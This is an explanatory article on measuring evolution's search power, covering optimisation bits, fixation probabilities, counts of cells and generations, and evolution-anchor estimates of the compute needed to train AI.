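# Estimating how much optimisation natural evolution has done: organism counts, speed limits and genomic rates

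## What it means to measure the search power of evolution

Human intelligence is a product of evolution by natural selection. Organisms vary in traits that affect how many offspring they leave, and their offspring partly inherit those traits. Over more than three billion years, this process led from single cells to people. Biologists have long tried to quantify it, and more recently forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have too. Some estimates count the organisms that lived and died along the way, while others measure how much adaptation resulted. The estimates use different units and lie tens of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) apart, so how much search evolution did depends on what one counts.

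Forecasters became interested in measuring evolution's search power because the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers both argued that if a blind process could produce human intelligence, human engineers could probably do the same before long. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, distinguished two versions of this argument. The first treats evolution's success as general evidence that the problem is not extremely hard. The second says that we should get similar results if we run evolutionary algorithms, programs that vary candidate designs and breed from the best, on computers fast enough to repeat the optimisation that natural selection did. This second version requires an estimate of how much optimisation that was. They named three ways to make one: from population sizes and generations, from mathematical speed limits on selection, and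 from rates of change in genomes. They also cautioned that observers will find a success in their own past however rare such successes are.

### Optimisation power in bits

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), proposed a way to measure how strongly a process steers outcomes towards a target. Rank all the possible outcomes from worst to best and find the one that actually happened. Count the outcomes at least as good as that one and divide by the total number. Optimisation power is the negative base-2 logarithm of the fraction:

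optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

The unit of optimisation is the bit, the information that settles one choice between two equally likely options. An outcome in the top one in 1,024 counts as 10 bits, since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, and an outcome in the top one in a million counts as about 20. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are good enough to qualify. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of getting the second best of eight outcomes, which counts as 2 bits because two of eight is a quarter.

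If some outcomes were likelier than others to begin with, the fraction becomes the probability of doing at least this well without an optimiser. This probability depends on what would have happened by default, which is hard to decide. Finding lunch takes much more optimisation in a desert than in a city. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* thought that choosing the default was more or less the whole problem. Evolutionary biologists have an easier choice than most, because they can use a well-developed theory of what happens to genes under mutation and chance alone, without selection.

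The measure also leaves out effort. If a combination lock has 1,024 settings, a person who opens it on the first guess and a person who tries every setting both end up with 10 bits. Readers of Yudkowsky's post objected that a measure of search should include the number of trials. He replied, in effect, that he was measuring the result, and that effort depends on the searcher, because a problem that is hard for one kind of search may be trivial for another, and changes that are close together for a human designer need not be close together for DNA under natural selection. That seems right, but it means that one number cannot measure both the effort a search took and the result it achieved.

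### What evolution ranks

Measuring optimisation in bits requires a ranking of outcomes, and the only ranking in natural selection is reproductive success. *Novelty and imitation within the brain*, a study of evolution-like search in simulated neural circuits, applies the same formula with fitness as the ranking, so a type at the median scores 1 bit and a type at the 75th percentile scores 2. The same calculation is impossible for human intelligence because nobody knows what fraction of all possible genomes would grow into something at least as clever as a person.

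Selection for offspring was also not the same as selection for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that larger brains burn energy and slow maturation, and that short lives in a deadly environment leave little time to benefit from learning. Much selection went into contests between immune systems and parasites, and more went into the chemistry by which cells get their energy, which an engineer with electricity can skip. A total for all of evolution therefore overestimates the search for intelligence, possibly by a huge amount.

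The ranking also changes over time. A variant that defeats this century's parasite may be useless against its successor. In that case selection did spread the variant, but the gain was temporary. Adding up optimisation over a billion years as if every generation had pushed towards one fixed target would count such gains repeatedly.

### What went in and what came out

People who have tried to measure evolution's search have counted four things. The simplest is the number of organisms. *The geologic history of primary productivity* (2023) estimates that between 10³⁹ and 10⁴⁰ cells have ever lived on Earth. Each cell was a kind of trial, in which a genome was exposed to an environment and either left descendants or did not. But most of those genomes were near-copies of ones that had already been tested in much the same environment.

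Others count computation, meaning the arithmetic a computer would need to imitate what nervous systems did over evolutionary history. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one elementary step of computer arithmetic. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used a total of about 10⁴¹ FLOP as one guide to how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI. Organisms and computation are both inputs to evolution, and either could be enormous without evolution achieving anything.

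On the output side, geneticists count adaptive substitutions. A substitution occurs when one gene variant replaces another throughout a population, and it is adaptive when selection rather than chance drove the change. This count comes close to the everyday idea of improvements made, but it gives trivial and momentous improvements equal weight.

The remaining output is information, in bits. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) describes selection as taking information from the environment and coding it into DNA. To quantify this, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, compare two sets of probabilities: ψ, the chance of finding each possible genotype (each version of the genetic sequence) when selection acts, and φ, the chance of finding it without selection. The information is the Kullback–Leibler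 divergence between them, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions lie:

D = Σ ψ log₂ (ψ/φ)

If DNA's four bases are equally likely at a site without selection, and selection makes one of them certain, the site holds log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Fixing *n* such sites gives 2*n* bits, and Yudkowsky's formula gives the same answer, because only one sequence in 4ⁿ is that good. The two measures differ when selection changes the probabilities without making one base certain. Suppose a site has two variants, equally likely without selection, and selection raises the chance of finding the better one to 90%. The site then holds about 0.53 bits. Many sites can each hold a fraction of a bit in this way, so the number of substitutions can't be converted into bits at a fixed rate.

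The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, so Hledík and colleagues put its maximum conceivable information content at 6 billion bits, and they think the true figure is probably far lower. Dividing 10³⁹ cells by that maximum gives more than 10²⁹ cells per bit. The comparison is unfair because nearly all those cells belonged to lineages that did not lead to humans, but no plausible correction for this would close the gap between cells and bits.

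Evolution searched far more effectively than blind sampling would have. If 10⁴⁰ organisms, a number on the scale of the whole history of life, had each carried a genome drawn at random, the best of them would typically have been around the top one in 10⁴⁰. That is 133 bits, enough to specify about 66 bases, which is less than a single gene of ordinary length. Eric Baum, whose 2004 estimate of 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ creatures Shulman and Bostrom cite, used his count to argue that evolution cannot have worked by brute force through the space of possible genomes. It got further because each generation starts from the survivors of the last, so partial successes accumulate. How fast they accumulate is a question for population genetics.

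### Mutation, recombination, selection and drift

Casillas and Barbadilla (2017), in *Molecular Population Genetics*, note that the forces in the field's founding theory still do the explaining today. Mutation, a copying change in the DNA, supplies new variants. The mutation rate, μ, is the chance of such a change per base per generation. Recombination shuffles variants between the two parental copies of the genome in sexual reproduction, so that useful mutations from different ancestors can end up together in one descendant. (Genes also move between populations, which matters less here.)

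Selection changes how common the variants are. In the simplest model, a type's share of the population after selection is its old share multiplied by its fitness and divided by the average fitness. Frank (2012) starts from this model in *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change*. The selection coefficient, *s*, is the relative advantage a variant gives its carrier. With *s* = 0.01, carriers leave 101 offspring for every 100 that others leave.

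Biologists describe selection on a whole population with the relative fitness variance, *V*. This is the variance in individuals' expected number of offspring, scaled so that the mean is one. If half the population has a relative fitness of 1.1 and half has 0.9, every individual is 0.1 from the mean, so *V* is 0.1², or 0.01. After one generation, the fitter half makes up 55% of the population. If everyone had equal fitness, *V* would be zero and selection would change nothing. Frank showed that *V* is proportional to the information a population gains through selection. *Natural selection. VI. Partitioning the information in fitness and characters* (2013) explains that variance is the right measure of fitness differences because it works as a distance between the population before selection and the population after it.

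Genetic drift is change in gene frequencies caused by chance in who reproduces, as when a rockfall kills the better-adapted goat. Such accidents nearly cancel out in a large population but not in a small one. To measure population size for this purpose, geneticists use the effective population size, *N*e, which is the size of an idealised population that would show the same amount of random genetic change as the real one. It is seldom the same as the census population size, the number of individuals alive. More than eight billion people are alive, yet Lewin and Eyre‐Walker (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Long‐Term Effective Population Sizes Across Eukaryotes*, give a human effective size of roughly 20,000. Their figure is an average over the age of the genetic variation that people carry, and for most of that time there were few people.

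### The odds for a new beneficial mutation

A helpful mutation can be lost by chance even in a large population, because it starts as a single copy. Charlesworth (2022), in *Fisher’s historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio*, traces this discovery to the statistician R. A. Fisher, who treated the copies of a new mutation like a family name that may die out. Suppose the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of rare independent events, with an average of 1 + *s*. The chance that a carrier leaves no offspring is then e^−(1+*s*). For small *s* this is about 37%, so more than a third of slightly beneficial mutations are lost in their first generation.

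J. B. S. Haldane calculated the chance, *P*, that a new mutation with advantage *s* survives in the long run. A mutation's line dies out if the lines of all its offspring die out, so 1 − *P* = e^−(1+*s*)*P*. For small *s*, *P* is close to 2*s*. A mutation with a 1% advantage therefore has about a 2% chance of spreading through a large population. On average it has to arise fifty times for one copy to take hold, and fifty independent occurrences give only about a 64% chance of at least one success. Charlesworth remarks that students are often surprised that a mutation with a 10% advantage still has about an 80% chance of being lost.

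The 2*s* rule is an approximation that overestimates the chance of success as *s* grows. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* (2019) reports simulations with 200,000 trials for each value of *s* in a population of 250,000. The success rate stayed close to 2*s* when *s* was small but fell below it as *s* increased. Uneven family sizes also lower the chance. *Haldane’s formula in Cannings models* (2021) gives a more general form of the rule, in which the chance is 2*s* divided by the variance in offspring number. That variance is about one in the standard model. If it were four, a mutation with a 1% advantage would succeed one time in 200.

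In smaller populations, or for weaker advantages, drift takes over. A neutral mutation, one with no effect on fitness, also has some chance of spreading to everyone by luck alone. With *N* individuals and one gene copy each, that chance is 1/*N*. *The look-ahead effect of phenotypic mutations* gives a formula that covers both cases:

chance of taking over = (1 − e^−2*s*) / (1 − e^−2*Ns*)

For an idealised population of 20,000 it gives these values:

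| Advantage *s* | *N* × *s* | Chance of taking over | Relative to a neutral mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 0.0198 | 396 times |
| 0.001 | 20 | 0.0020 | 40 times |
| 0.0001 | 2 | 0.00020 | 4.1 times |
| 0.00001 | 0.2 | 0.000061 | 1.2 times |
| 0.000001 | 0.02 | 0.000051 | 1.02 times |

Selection decides the outcome in the top rows, but the advantage hardly matters by the bottom row. The change comes around *s* = 1/*N*. For real populations, Casillas and Barbadilla state the rule using the effective size, *N*e. Drift dominates when *N*e × *s* is below one, and selection dominates when it is above one.

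That line depends on the species. For humans, with an effective size of 20,000, it lies at an advantage of one in 20,000. Lewin and Eyre‐Walker cite an effective size of more than 400 million for the cholera bacterium, which puts the line below one in 400 million. Selection could easily act on a mutation that improved the bacterium's reproduction by one part in a million, but the fate of a mutation with the same advantage in humans would be almost entirely luck.

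## Counting organisms, cells and generations

Ecologists estimate the number of organisms in the world by counting a sample and scaling it up. For small organisms, they measure how many live in a litre of water or a square metre of soil and multiply by the size of the habitat. For larger ones, it is often easier to estimate the group's total mass and divide by the mass of one individual.

### What is alive now

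Most living things are prokaryotes, the single-celled bacteria and archaea, which have no cell nucleus. Their best-measured habitat is the ocean. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, estimated the number there from three data sets. The first gave the average concentration of cells in each of three depth zones, which they multiplied by the depth of each zone and the area of the ocean to get 1.7 × 10²⁹ cells. The second contained almost 40,000 measurements, which they sorted into layers 100 metres thick to get 1.3 × 10²⁹. The third, based on counts of fluorescently labelled cells, gave 8 × 10²⁸. They took the geometric mean, 1.2 × 10²⁹, as their estimate and put the disagreement between the three at about 1.5-fold.

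Life underground is much harder to sample. Flemming and Wuertz, in *Bacteria and archaea on Earth and their abundance in biofilms*, added up the main habitats and got 1.2 × 10³⁰ prokaryotes in all. A dental review, *On the Pathogenicity of the Oral Biofilm*, lists the parts of their total:

| Habitat | Bacteria and archaea |
|---|---|
| Deep beneath the ocean floor | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Deep beneath the continents | 3 × 10²⁹ |
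| Soil | 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Ocean water | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| Upper ocean sediment | 5 × 10²⁸ |

The underground figures could easily be off by a factor of two or more. For the continents alone, *The biomass and biodiversity of the continental subsurface* (2018) gives a range of 2 to 6 × 10²⁹ cells. An older count put the world total at 5 × 10³⁰, about four times the newer total. The estimate fell partly because researchers drilled in more varied places, which cut estimates of the microbial mass beneath the sea floor about a hundredfold. For total mass, Bar-On and colleagues put bacteria at 70 billion tonnes of carbon, with a tenfold uncertainty either way, while *The biomass and biodiversity of the continental subsurface* gives 23 to 31 billion tonnes for bacteria and archaea together. A round figure of 10³⁰ living cells is probably right to within a factor of several.

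Nematodes (tiny roundworms) are the most numerous animals. *Soil nematode abundance and functional group composition at a global scale* (van den Hoogen, Geisen and colleagues, 2019) maps them from 6,759 soil samples and estimates that the world's surface soils contain (4.4 ± 0.64) × 10²⁰. Together they weigh about 300 million tonnes, or less than a millionth of a gram each. Their number strongly affects estimates of how much computation nervous systems have done.

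Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, estimated the number of insects and other arthropods on land from about 7,000 measurements at some 500 sites. They grouped the sites by type of environment, such as desert or boreal forest, and multiplied the average density in each type by its area. This gave 10¹⁹ soil arthropods, with a range from half to twice that. More than 95% of them are mites and springtails, which are not insects, so soil insects number less than 5 × 10¹⁷. Ants that live on or in the ground account for about 5 × 10¹⁶, with a range of 1 to 9 × 10¹⁶. Arthropods above ground are larger but add few individuals. The true errors may be bigger than these ranges, since researchers tend to sample in rich countries and in the seasons when arthropods are plentiful.

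Counts of vertebrates are surprisingly poor. *Global abundance estimates for 9,700 bird species* bases its figures on eBird, a database of birdwatchers' sightings. It uses places where both sightings and actual density are available to work out how the two are related, then combines that relation with each species' traits to estimate numbers for the rest of the world. The median estimate is about 50 billion birds, but the mean is 428 billion because the range of possible totals has a long upper tail.

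Fish numbers are usually estimated from total mass. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that all fish together contain 0.7 billion tonnes of carbon. That would mean 7 × 10¹⁴ fish if the average fish contained one gram of carbon, or 7 × 10¹³ if it contained ten, but nobody has a good figure for this average. Reducing Suffering's *How many wild animals are there* gives ranges of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ or more for fish and 10¹¹ to 10¹² for mammals, which its author describes as amateur. On any of these estimates, nematodes outnumber vertebrates by at least several hundred thousand to one.

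### How much DNA is alive

Life can also be measured by its total DNA instead of its number of organisms. *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* (Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell, 2015) puts the total at (5.3 ± 3.6) × 10³¹ megabases (millions of base pairs). That is about 5 × 10³⁷ base pairs, which would weigh about 50 billion tonnes.

"An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere" estimates the number of cells in each major group and multiplies it by the group's average genome size. For prokaryotes, it uses the older count of 5 × 10³⁰ cells, which at 3.2 megabases each gives 1.6 × 10³¹ megabases. For plants, it averages four estimates of total mass and divides by 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ grams per cell, giving about 6 × 10²⁷ cells. Elsewhere the paper gives 2.4 × 10²⁸ plant cells, apparently because it uses the sum of the four estimates rather than their mean. The average plant genome in its data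 is almost 6,000 megabases, so plants hold 3.6 × 10³¹ megabases, more than two-thirds of the world total. Animals and viruses add only about 4 × 10²⁹ megabases each.

Rougher methods gave similar answers. Landenmark and colleagues multiplied typical concentrations of DNA in water and soil by the world's volume of water and mass of soil, and got a little over 10³¹ megabases for each. They also estimated 5.9 × 10³¹ megabases for the whole biosphere by assuming that DNA makes up 3% of the carbon in cells.

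With the newer figure of 1.2 × 10³⁰ prokaryotes, their share falls to about 4 × 10³⁰ megabases and the total to about 4 × 10³¹, well within the original margin of error. The plant figure is less certain. The DNA estimate converts all plant mass into cells with full genomes, but Bar-On and colleagues point out that about 70% of that mass is stems and trunks, which consist mainly of cell wall. Landenmark and colleagues call their total a lower bound, partly because they counted only one copy of the genome per cell in every group except animals, but their plant figure could well be too high.

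Total DNA has the same weakness as a cell count when used to measure search, because nearly all of it is duplicate. Landenmark and colleagues argue that every copy should count because even two clones interact differently with their surroundings. That may be reasonable in ecology, but copying a gene is not the same as discovering a new one. The cells of an oak, for example, carry almost the same genome, and natural selection mostly acts on the tree as a whole.

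### Every cell that ever lived

To get from the living to all the cells in Earth's history takes a record of how productive the planet used to be. *The geologic history of primary productivity*, the source of the estimate of 10³⁹ to 10⁴⁰ cells, builds that record from primary production, the carbon that organisms take from inorganic sources such as carbon dioxide and turn into organic molecules. Today this amounts to about 250 billion tonnes a year, roughly half on land and half in the sea. Its lead author describes the steps in a popular account, Crockford, in *How much life has ever existed on Earth?*

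Much of the evidence about past production comes from sulfate in ancient salt deposits. Reactions high in the atmosphere leave oxygen gas slightly short of the isotope oxygen-17. Photosynthesis releases oxygen without that shortfall, so the more photosynthesis there was, the smaller the shortfall in the air. Sulfate that formed with oxygen from the air preserves a trace of the shortfall. To calculate the rate of production from this trace, geologists also have to estimate how much carbon dioxide and oxygen the air contained.

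Crockford's team compiled estimates from this method and others and added them up from the origin of life to the present, getting a total of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ tonnes of carbon. Today's rate would yield the upper figure over four billion years. Even the lower figure is about 100 times all the carbon on Earth, which is possible because organisms reuse the same atoms.

The team then worked out which organisms were responsible for this production, using evidence such as biomarkers (molecular fossils characteristic of particular groups) and the oldest known forests. Land plants probably contributed the most carbon despite appearing late, though cyanobacteria (bacteria that photosynthesise like plants) may have contributed more. Cyanobacteria probably rank first by number of cells.

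The last step was to convert carbon into cells, using the modern ratio between production and cell numbers. Crockford compares this to estimating how many people there are from how much food they eat. If the low ends of the two ranges correspond, and the high ends do too, the ratio is one cell for every 10⁻¹³ grams of carbon. A typical marine prokaryote contains about a ninth of that. The difference seems plausible, because organisms burn much of the carbon they take in and plants store a good deal of it in wood. But before there were land plants, more of the carbon would have gone to microbes, so each tonne might have supported more cells than it does today.

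A simple calculation gives much the same total. If 10³⁰ cells had been alive at all times for four billion years, and each had been replaced once a year, 4 × 10³⁹ cells would have lived. The published range of 10³⁹ to 10⁴⁰ corresponds to an average cell lifetime of about five months to four years.

Hardly any cells reproduce at that average rate. *Subsurface Biomes and Their Inhabitants* puts about 70% of all bacterial and archaeal cells underground, and according to Bar-On and colleagues, microbes there take several months to thousands of years to replace themselves. If 7 × 10²⁹ buried cells are replaced once a century and 10²⁹ ocean cells once a month, the buried cells produce 7 × 10²⁷ new cells a year and the ocean cells 1.2 × 10³⁰, about 170 times as many. On these assumptions, the ocean alone would account for nearly 5 × 10³⁹ cells over four billion years.

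*The geologic history of primary productivity* identifies the early Proterozoic, which includes the first great rise of oxygen about 2.4 billion years ago, as the time when productivity is most uncertain. Before that, life may have been scarce. Photosynthesis needs a supply of electrons, which plants and cyanobacteria get from water. Earlier microbes depended on rarer substances such as hydrogen and dissolved iron, and Ward, Rasmussen and Fischer (2018), in *Primary Productivity was Limited by Electron Donors*, conclude that the supply of these substances limited production. Stanford's *Ancient die-off greater than the dinosaur extinction* describes chemical evidence, from a mineral called barite, of a later and enormous drop in life about 2.05 billion years ago.

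Lower production early in life's history would not change the total much. If production in the first 1.5 billion years was only 1% of its later level, the sum for four billion years falls by a little over a third. Early production matters more for judging how much searching evolution did to find its early inventions, because the genetic code, the machinery that builds proteins and photosynthesis all date from that period. The cells that lived while these were evolving could have been a small fraction of the total, but the size of that fraction is unknown.

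Animals are a tiny part of the count. If soil nematodes had been as numerous as they are today for 500 million years, and each had lived for a month, their total would be about 3 × 10³⁰. That is close to the bottom of Eric Baum's range of 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ creatures, and the top matches the estimate for all cells. The width of his range could equally come from the choice between counting animals and counting all cells as from uncertainty about one number.

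### Generations along one line of descent

Most of those organisms lived in parallel. The number of successive rounds of selection is the number of generations in a single line of descent, which is the time elapsed divided by the length of a generation.

The lines leading to humans and chimpanzees separated roughly 6 million years ago. At 25 years per generation, that is about 240,000 generations on the human side. Most estimates of the date fall between 5 and 10 million years ago, and the average generation probably lasted between 20 and 30 years, so the number could be from about 170,000 to 500,000.

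A variant with a 1% advantage takes about 2,000 generations to spread from one copy through an idealised population of 20,000 individuals with one gene copy each. At that rate, only about 120 such variants could have spread strictly one after another since the split. However, many variants can spread at the same time, and a large part of the debate over evolution's speed limits is about how many.

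The theorist Robert Worden used a figure of 100 million generations for the longer period since early animals. If animals go back about 600 million years, this implies an average generation of six years. Ape generations are longer, but most of our animal ancestors were small and probably bred much sooner. An average of one year would give 600 million generations.

The single-celled ancestors came before that, over some 3 billion years, and nobody knows how often they divided. The assumed generation time makes an enormous difference:

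| Stretch of the human line | Assumed generation time | Generations |
|---|---|---|
| Since the split from chimpanzees, 6 million years | 30 years | 200,000 |
| | 25 years | 240,000 |
| | 20 years | 300,000 |
| Since early animals, 600 million years | 6 years | 100 million |
| | 1 year | 600 million |
| Single-celled ancestors, 3 billion years | 1 year | 3 billion |
| | 1 day | 1.1 trillion |
| | 1 hour | 26 trillion |

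Under any of these assumptions, the great majority of the generations in our ancestry came before animals existed. The average cell lifetime of about a year is a poor guide to generation time in the single-celled stage, because the average includes so many nearly dormant cells underground.

### Mutations and possible proteins

Most bacteria are exact copies of their parent, so counting new mutations gives a better estimate of the number of distinct trials than counting cells. Bacteria typically make a few errors for every ten billion bases they copy. At three errors per ten billion, a bacterium with an average genome of 3.2 million bases passes on about one new mutation in every thousand divisions.

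An abundant species of gut bacteria might have a population of about 10¹¹ in one person. If each bacterium divides once a day, the population produces 100 million new mutations a day. Each of the 3.2 million bases in the genome can change into three others, so there are about 10 million possible single-base changes, and each occurs about ten times a day on average. A larger population would mostly repeat changes that already occur in this one, which is one reason why most organisms add little to the search.

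If the world's 10³⁰ prokaryotes divide once a year on average, with one mutation per thousand new cells, they produce about 3 × 10²⁴ mutations a day. At the same rate, 10⁴⁰ cells over the whole history of life would have produced 10³⁷ mutations.

The number of possible proteins is far larger. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. Bacterial proteins are commonly around 300 amino acids long, and there are 20³⁰⁰, or about 10³⁹⁰, possible chains of that length. A short protein of 100 amino acids still has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences. If each of the 10⁴⁰ cells that ever lived had made a different protein, they could have covered every possible sequence only up to a length of 30 amino acids.

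But this comparison is almost no guide to how hard it is to evolve a useful protein, partly because it leaves out how many of the possible sequences would work. If one random sequence in a trillion did some job passably well, a trillion random trials would be likely to produce one. If only one in 10⁶⁰ did, random sampling by all the organisms in Earth's history would probably not have produced any.

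It also leaves out how the working sequences are arranged relative to one another. A lock with 300 dials, each with 20 positions, could take 10³⁹⁰ attempts to open if nothing shows which dials are right until all of them are. If each dial clicks at its correct position, a person can set the dials one at a time, in at most 5,700 changes. Evolution is in the easier situation when each small change towards a better protein is itself an improvement, because selection can then spread one change before the next occurs.

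In the population of 10¹¹ bacteria, the wait for an improvement depends heavily on how many changes it needs and whether the bacteria can survive with only some of them, even if the mutation rate and the length of the protein stay the same. Any particular single-base change has about a one in 10¹⁰ chance of occurring in a division, so an improvement that needs only one change will arise several times a day. If an improvement needs two particular changes and either one alone is fatal, both must occur in the same division, which has a chance of about one in 10²⁰. The population would wait a billion days on average, or nearly 3 million years. With three changes of this kind, the wait would be about two million times the age of the universe. But if the first change is harmless on its own, some bacteria can carry it for many generations until the second occurs, and the wait may be far shorter.

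## Estimating the computation that evolution used

Counting organisms gives a bacterium and a chimpanzee the same weight, but in a computer rerun of evolution, the chimpanzee would take vastly more computation to simulate. In an evolutionary algorithm, producing new variants takes little computation. Most of it usually goes into the fitness function, the test that decides which variants get to breed. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if the goal is intelligence, this test plausibly has to simulate a brain as it develops, learns and thinks, so they counted neurons instead of organisms.

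### Shulman and Bostrom's estimate

They began with 10¹⁹ insects and gave each one the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, for a total of 10²⁴ neurons. They meant this to be a high estimate because, although a honeybee has nearly a million neurons, most small insects may have only a few thousand. Multiplying by ten to cover small crustaceans, birds, mammals and other animals gave 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time. Humans add very little to this total, since before farming there were fewer than ten million people, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons between them.

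Newer counts suggest that the insect figure is too high, because nearly all of the 10¹⁹ arthropods in the world's soils are mites and springtails. If those have 3,000 neurons each, and up to 5 × 10¹⁷ soil insects have 100,000 each, the total is about 8 × 10²² neurons, less than a tenth of what Shulman and Bostrom assumed.

That error is small compared with the uncertainty about how much computation it takes to simulate one neuron. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP per simulated second. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces the electrical behaviour of the cell membrane, takes 1.2 million. Models that divide each neuron into many compartments take 1,000 to 10,000 times more than that. A model that treats groups of neurons as single units could take 100 to 1,000 times less computation than the simple one.

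Shulman and Bostrom estimated that a computer would need a speed of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year. Bostrom repeated the range in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). These figures are speeds, so they aren't directly comparable with totals. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the total is 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP.

The lower end of the range does not follow from the inputs. The least demanding model needs about 1 FLOP/s per neuron, so simulating 10²⁵ neurons at a billion times real speed would take 10³⁴ FLOP/s, a thousand times the published figure. Correcting this raises the lower end of the total to about 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP.

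In 2012 the fastest supercomputer ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster about every 6.7 years. A century at that pace adds 15 orders of magnitude, which reaches only the published minimum for matching evolution's computation. Shulman and Bostrom thought engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, but they could not tell whether this would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

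### Cotra's evolution anchor

Cotra wanted to know how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning one that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, using the algorithms of 2020. She took several biological quantities as guides and called them anchors. The evolution anchor assumes that human methods of designing and training AI are about as efficient as natural selection. On that assumption, training would take about as much computation as all animal nervous systems have done since the first neurons:

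10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s per animal × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Cotra took the time from TimeTree, an online database of when groups of organisms diverged. It puts the split between animals and their nearest relatives about 600 million years ago, or 1.9 × 10¹⁶ seconds, which she rounded down. For the number of animals, she used the middle of a range of 10²⁰ to 10²² nematodes from Reducing Suffering's amateur estimates. For the speed, she started from the roughly 7,500 synapses (connections between neurons) in *C. elegans*, the best-studied nematode, and assumed about one operation per synapse per second.

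Cotra used a nematode as the typical animal because tiny animals have probably done most of the computing. At 10⁴ FLOP/s each, 10²¹ nematodes perform 10²⁵ FLOP every second. Seven billion people, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, perform nearly as many, 7 × 10²⁴. But there have been billions of people for only about two centuries. Ten million hunter-gatherers would have performed about 10²² FLOP every second, a thousandth of the nematodes' total. Cotra calls her typical animal the "average ancestor", which is misleading because nearly all the animals she counted belonged to lineages that did not lead to humans.

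Cotra wrote that she had not investigated the inputs very thoroughly and had spent less time on this anchor than on any other. She spread the estimate widely, with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and a longer tail towards low values. She thought there was a case for lowering the centre of the distribution, because engineers could use smaller populations and less noisy tests of fitness. She left it where it was, partly to make up for computation she had not counted. For early animals with only a few neurons, for example, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system.

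In her final forecast, she gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10% and gave about another 10% to the possibility that training would take more computation than any of her anchors implied. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) collected the main criticisms in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. One critic, Marius Hobbhahn, would cut the weight to 3% because evolutionary algorithms are inefficient. Programmers now train neural networks by gradient descent, which calculates whether to raise or lower each adjustable number in the network. Natural selection gets far less information from an animal's whole life, only its number of offspring, which depends heavily on luck.

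### Which input matters most

The table below changes one of Cotra's inputs at a time and keeps the others at her values. The lower animal count is the survey figure for soil nematodes. The computing speeds per animal are Shulman and Bostrom's estimates of the computation per neuron, multiplied by the 302 neurons of *C. elegans*.

| Input changed | New value | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 10⁴¹ |
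| Time | 600 million years, without rounding | 1.9 × 10⁴¹ |
| | 1 billion years | 3.2 × 10⁴¹ |
| Animals alive at once | 4.4 × 10²⁰ | 4.4 × 10⁴⁰ |
| | 10²² | 10⁴² |
| FLOP/s per animal | 300 (groups of neurons as units) | 3 × 10³⁹ |
| | 3 × 10⁵ (simple neurons) | 3 × 10⁴² |
| | 3.6 × 10⁸ (Hodgkin–Huxley neurons) | 3.6 × 10⁴⁵ |
| | 3.6 × 10¹² (neurons with many compartments) | 3.6 × 10⁴⁹ |

The estimate varies by a factor of about three with uncertainty in the length of time, about twenty with the number of animals, and ten orders of magnitude with the computing speed per animal. Counting nematodes more accurately would therefore improve the estimate very little.

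Human brains raise the same difficulty. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that the report from which Cotra took her brain figure lists estimates from 10¹² to 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The spread comes from disagreement about how much of a neuron's activity is computation and how much just keeps the cell alive, not from uncertainty about how many neurons people have.

Counting only neurons also assigns no computation to the first three billion years of life, when evolution produced the genetic code, complex cells and sex. The AI researcher Shane Legg defended a late starting point, arguing that the important lessons for AI lie in the structure of nervous systems. Eric Baum disagreed because he thought that the earlier organisation of the genome had made later evolution a better search. If Baum is right, a rerun that starts with a simple net of nerve cells relies on a great deal of earlier evolution that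 the estimate doesn't count.

### Energy as a limit on computation

The forecaster Ege Erdil treated the whole Earth as a computer with a limited supply of energy, without considering neurons. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least *kT* ln 2 joules, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. At 3 K, roughly the temperature of empty space, this minimum is 3 × 10⁻²³ joules. The Earth receives about 4 × 10²⁴ joules from the Sun each year, enough for about 10⁴⁷ erasures.

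Erdil then made four deductions, which Ahuja and Schmidt set out:

- The Earth's surface is at about 300 K, not 3 K, which makes each erasure a hundred times more expensive.
- One FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures.
- Real physical systems use 10,000 to 100,000 times more energy than the minimum.
- Only one part in 100 to 1,000 of the Sun's energy goes into anything relevant to evolution.

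The four deductions together remove between 10 and 13 orders of magnitude. Erdil settled on 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years. The billion-year total would be 10⁴⁶ if all four deductions were at their smallest and 10⁴³ if all were at their largest. The incoming energy is one of the most accurately known numbers in any of these estimates, but the deductions are guesses, and the third and fourth together remove up to eight orders of magnitude.

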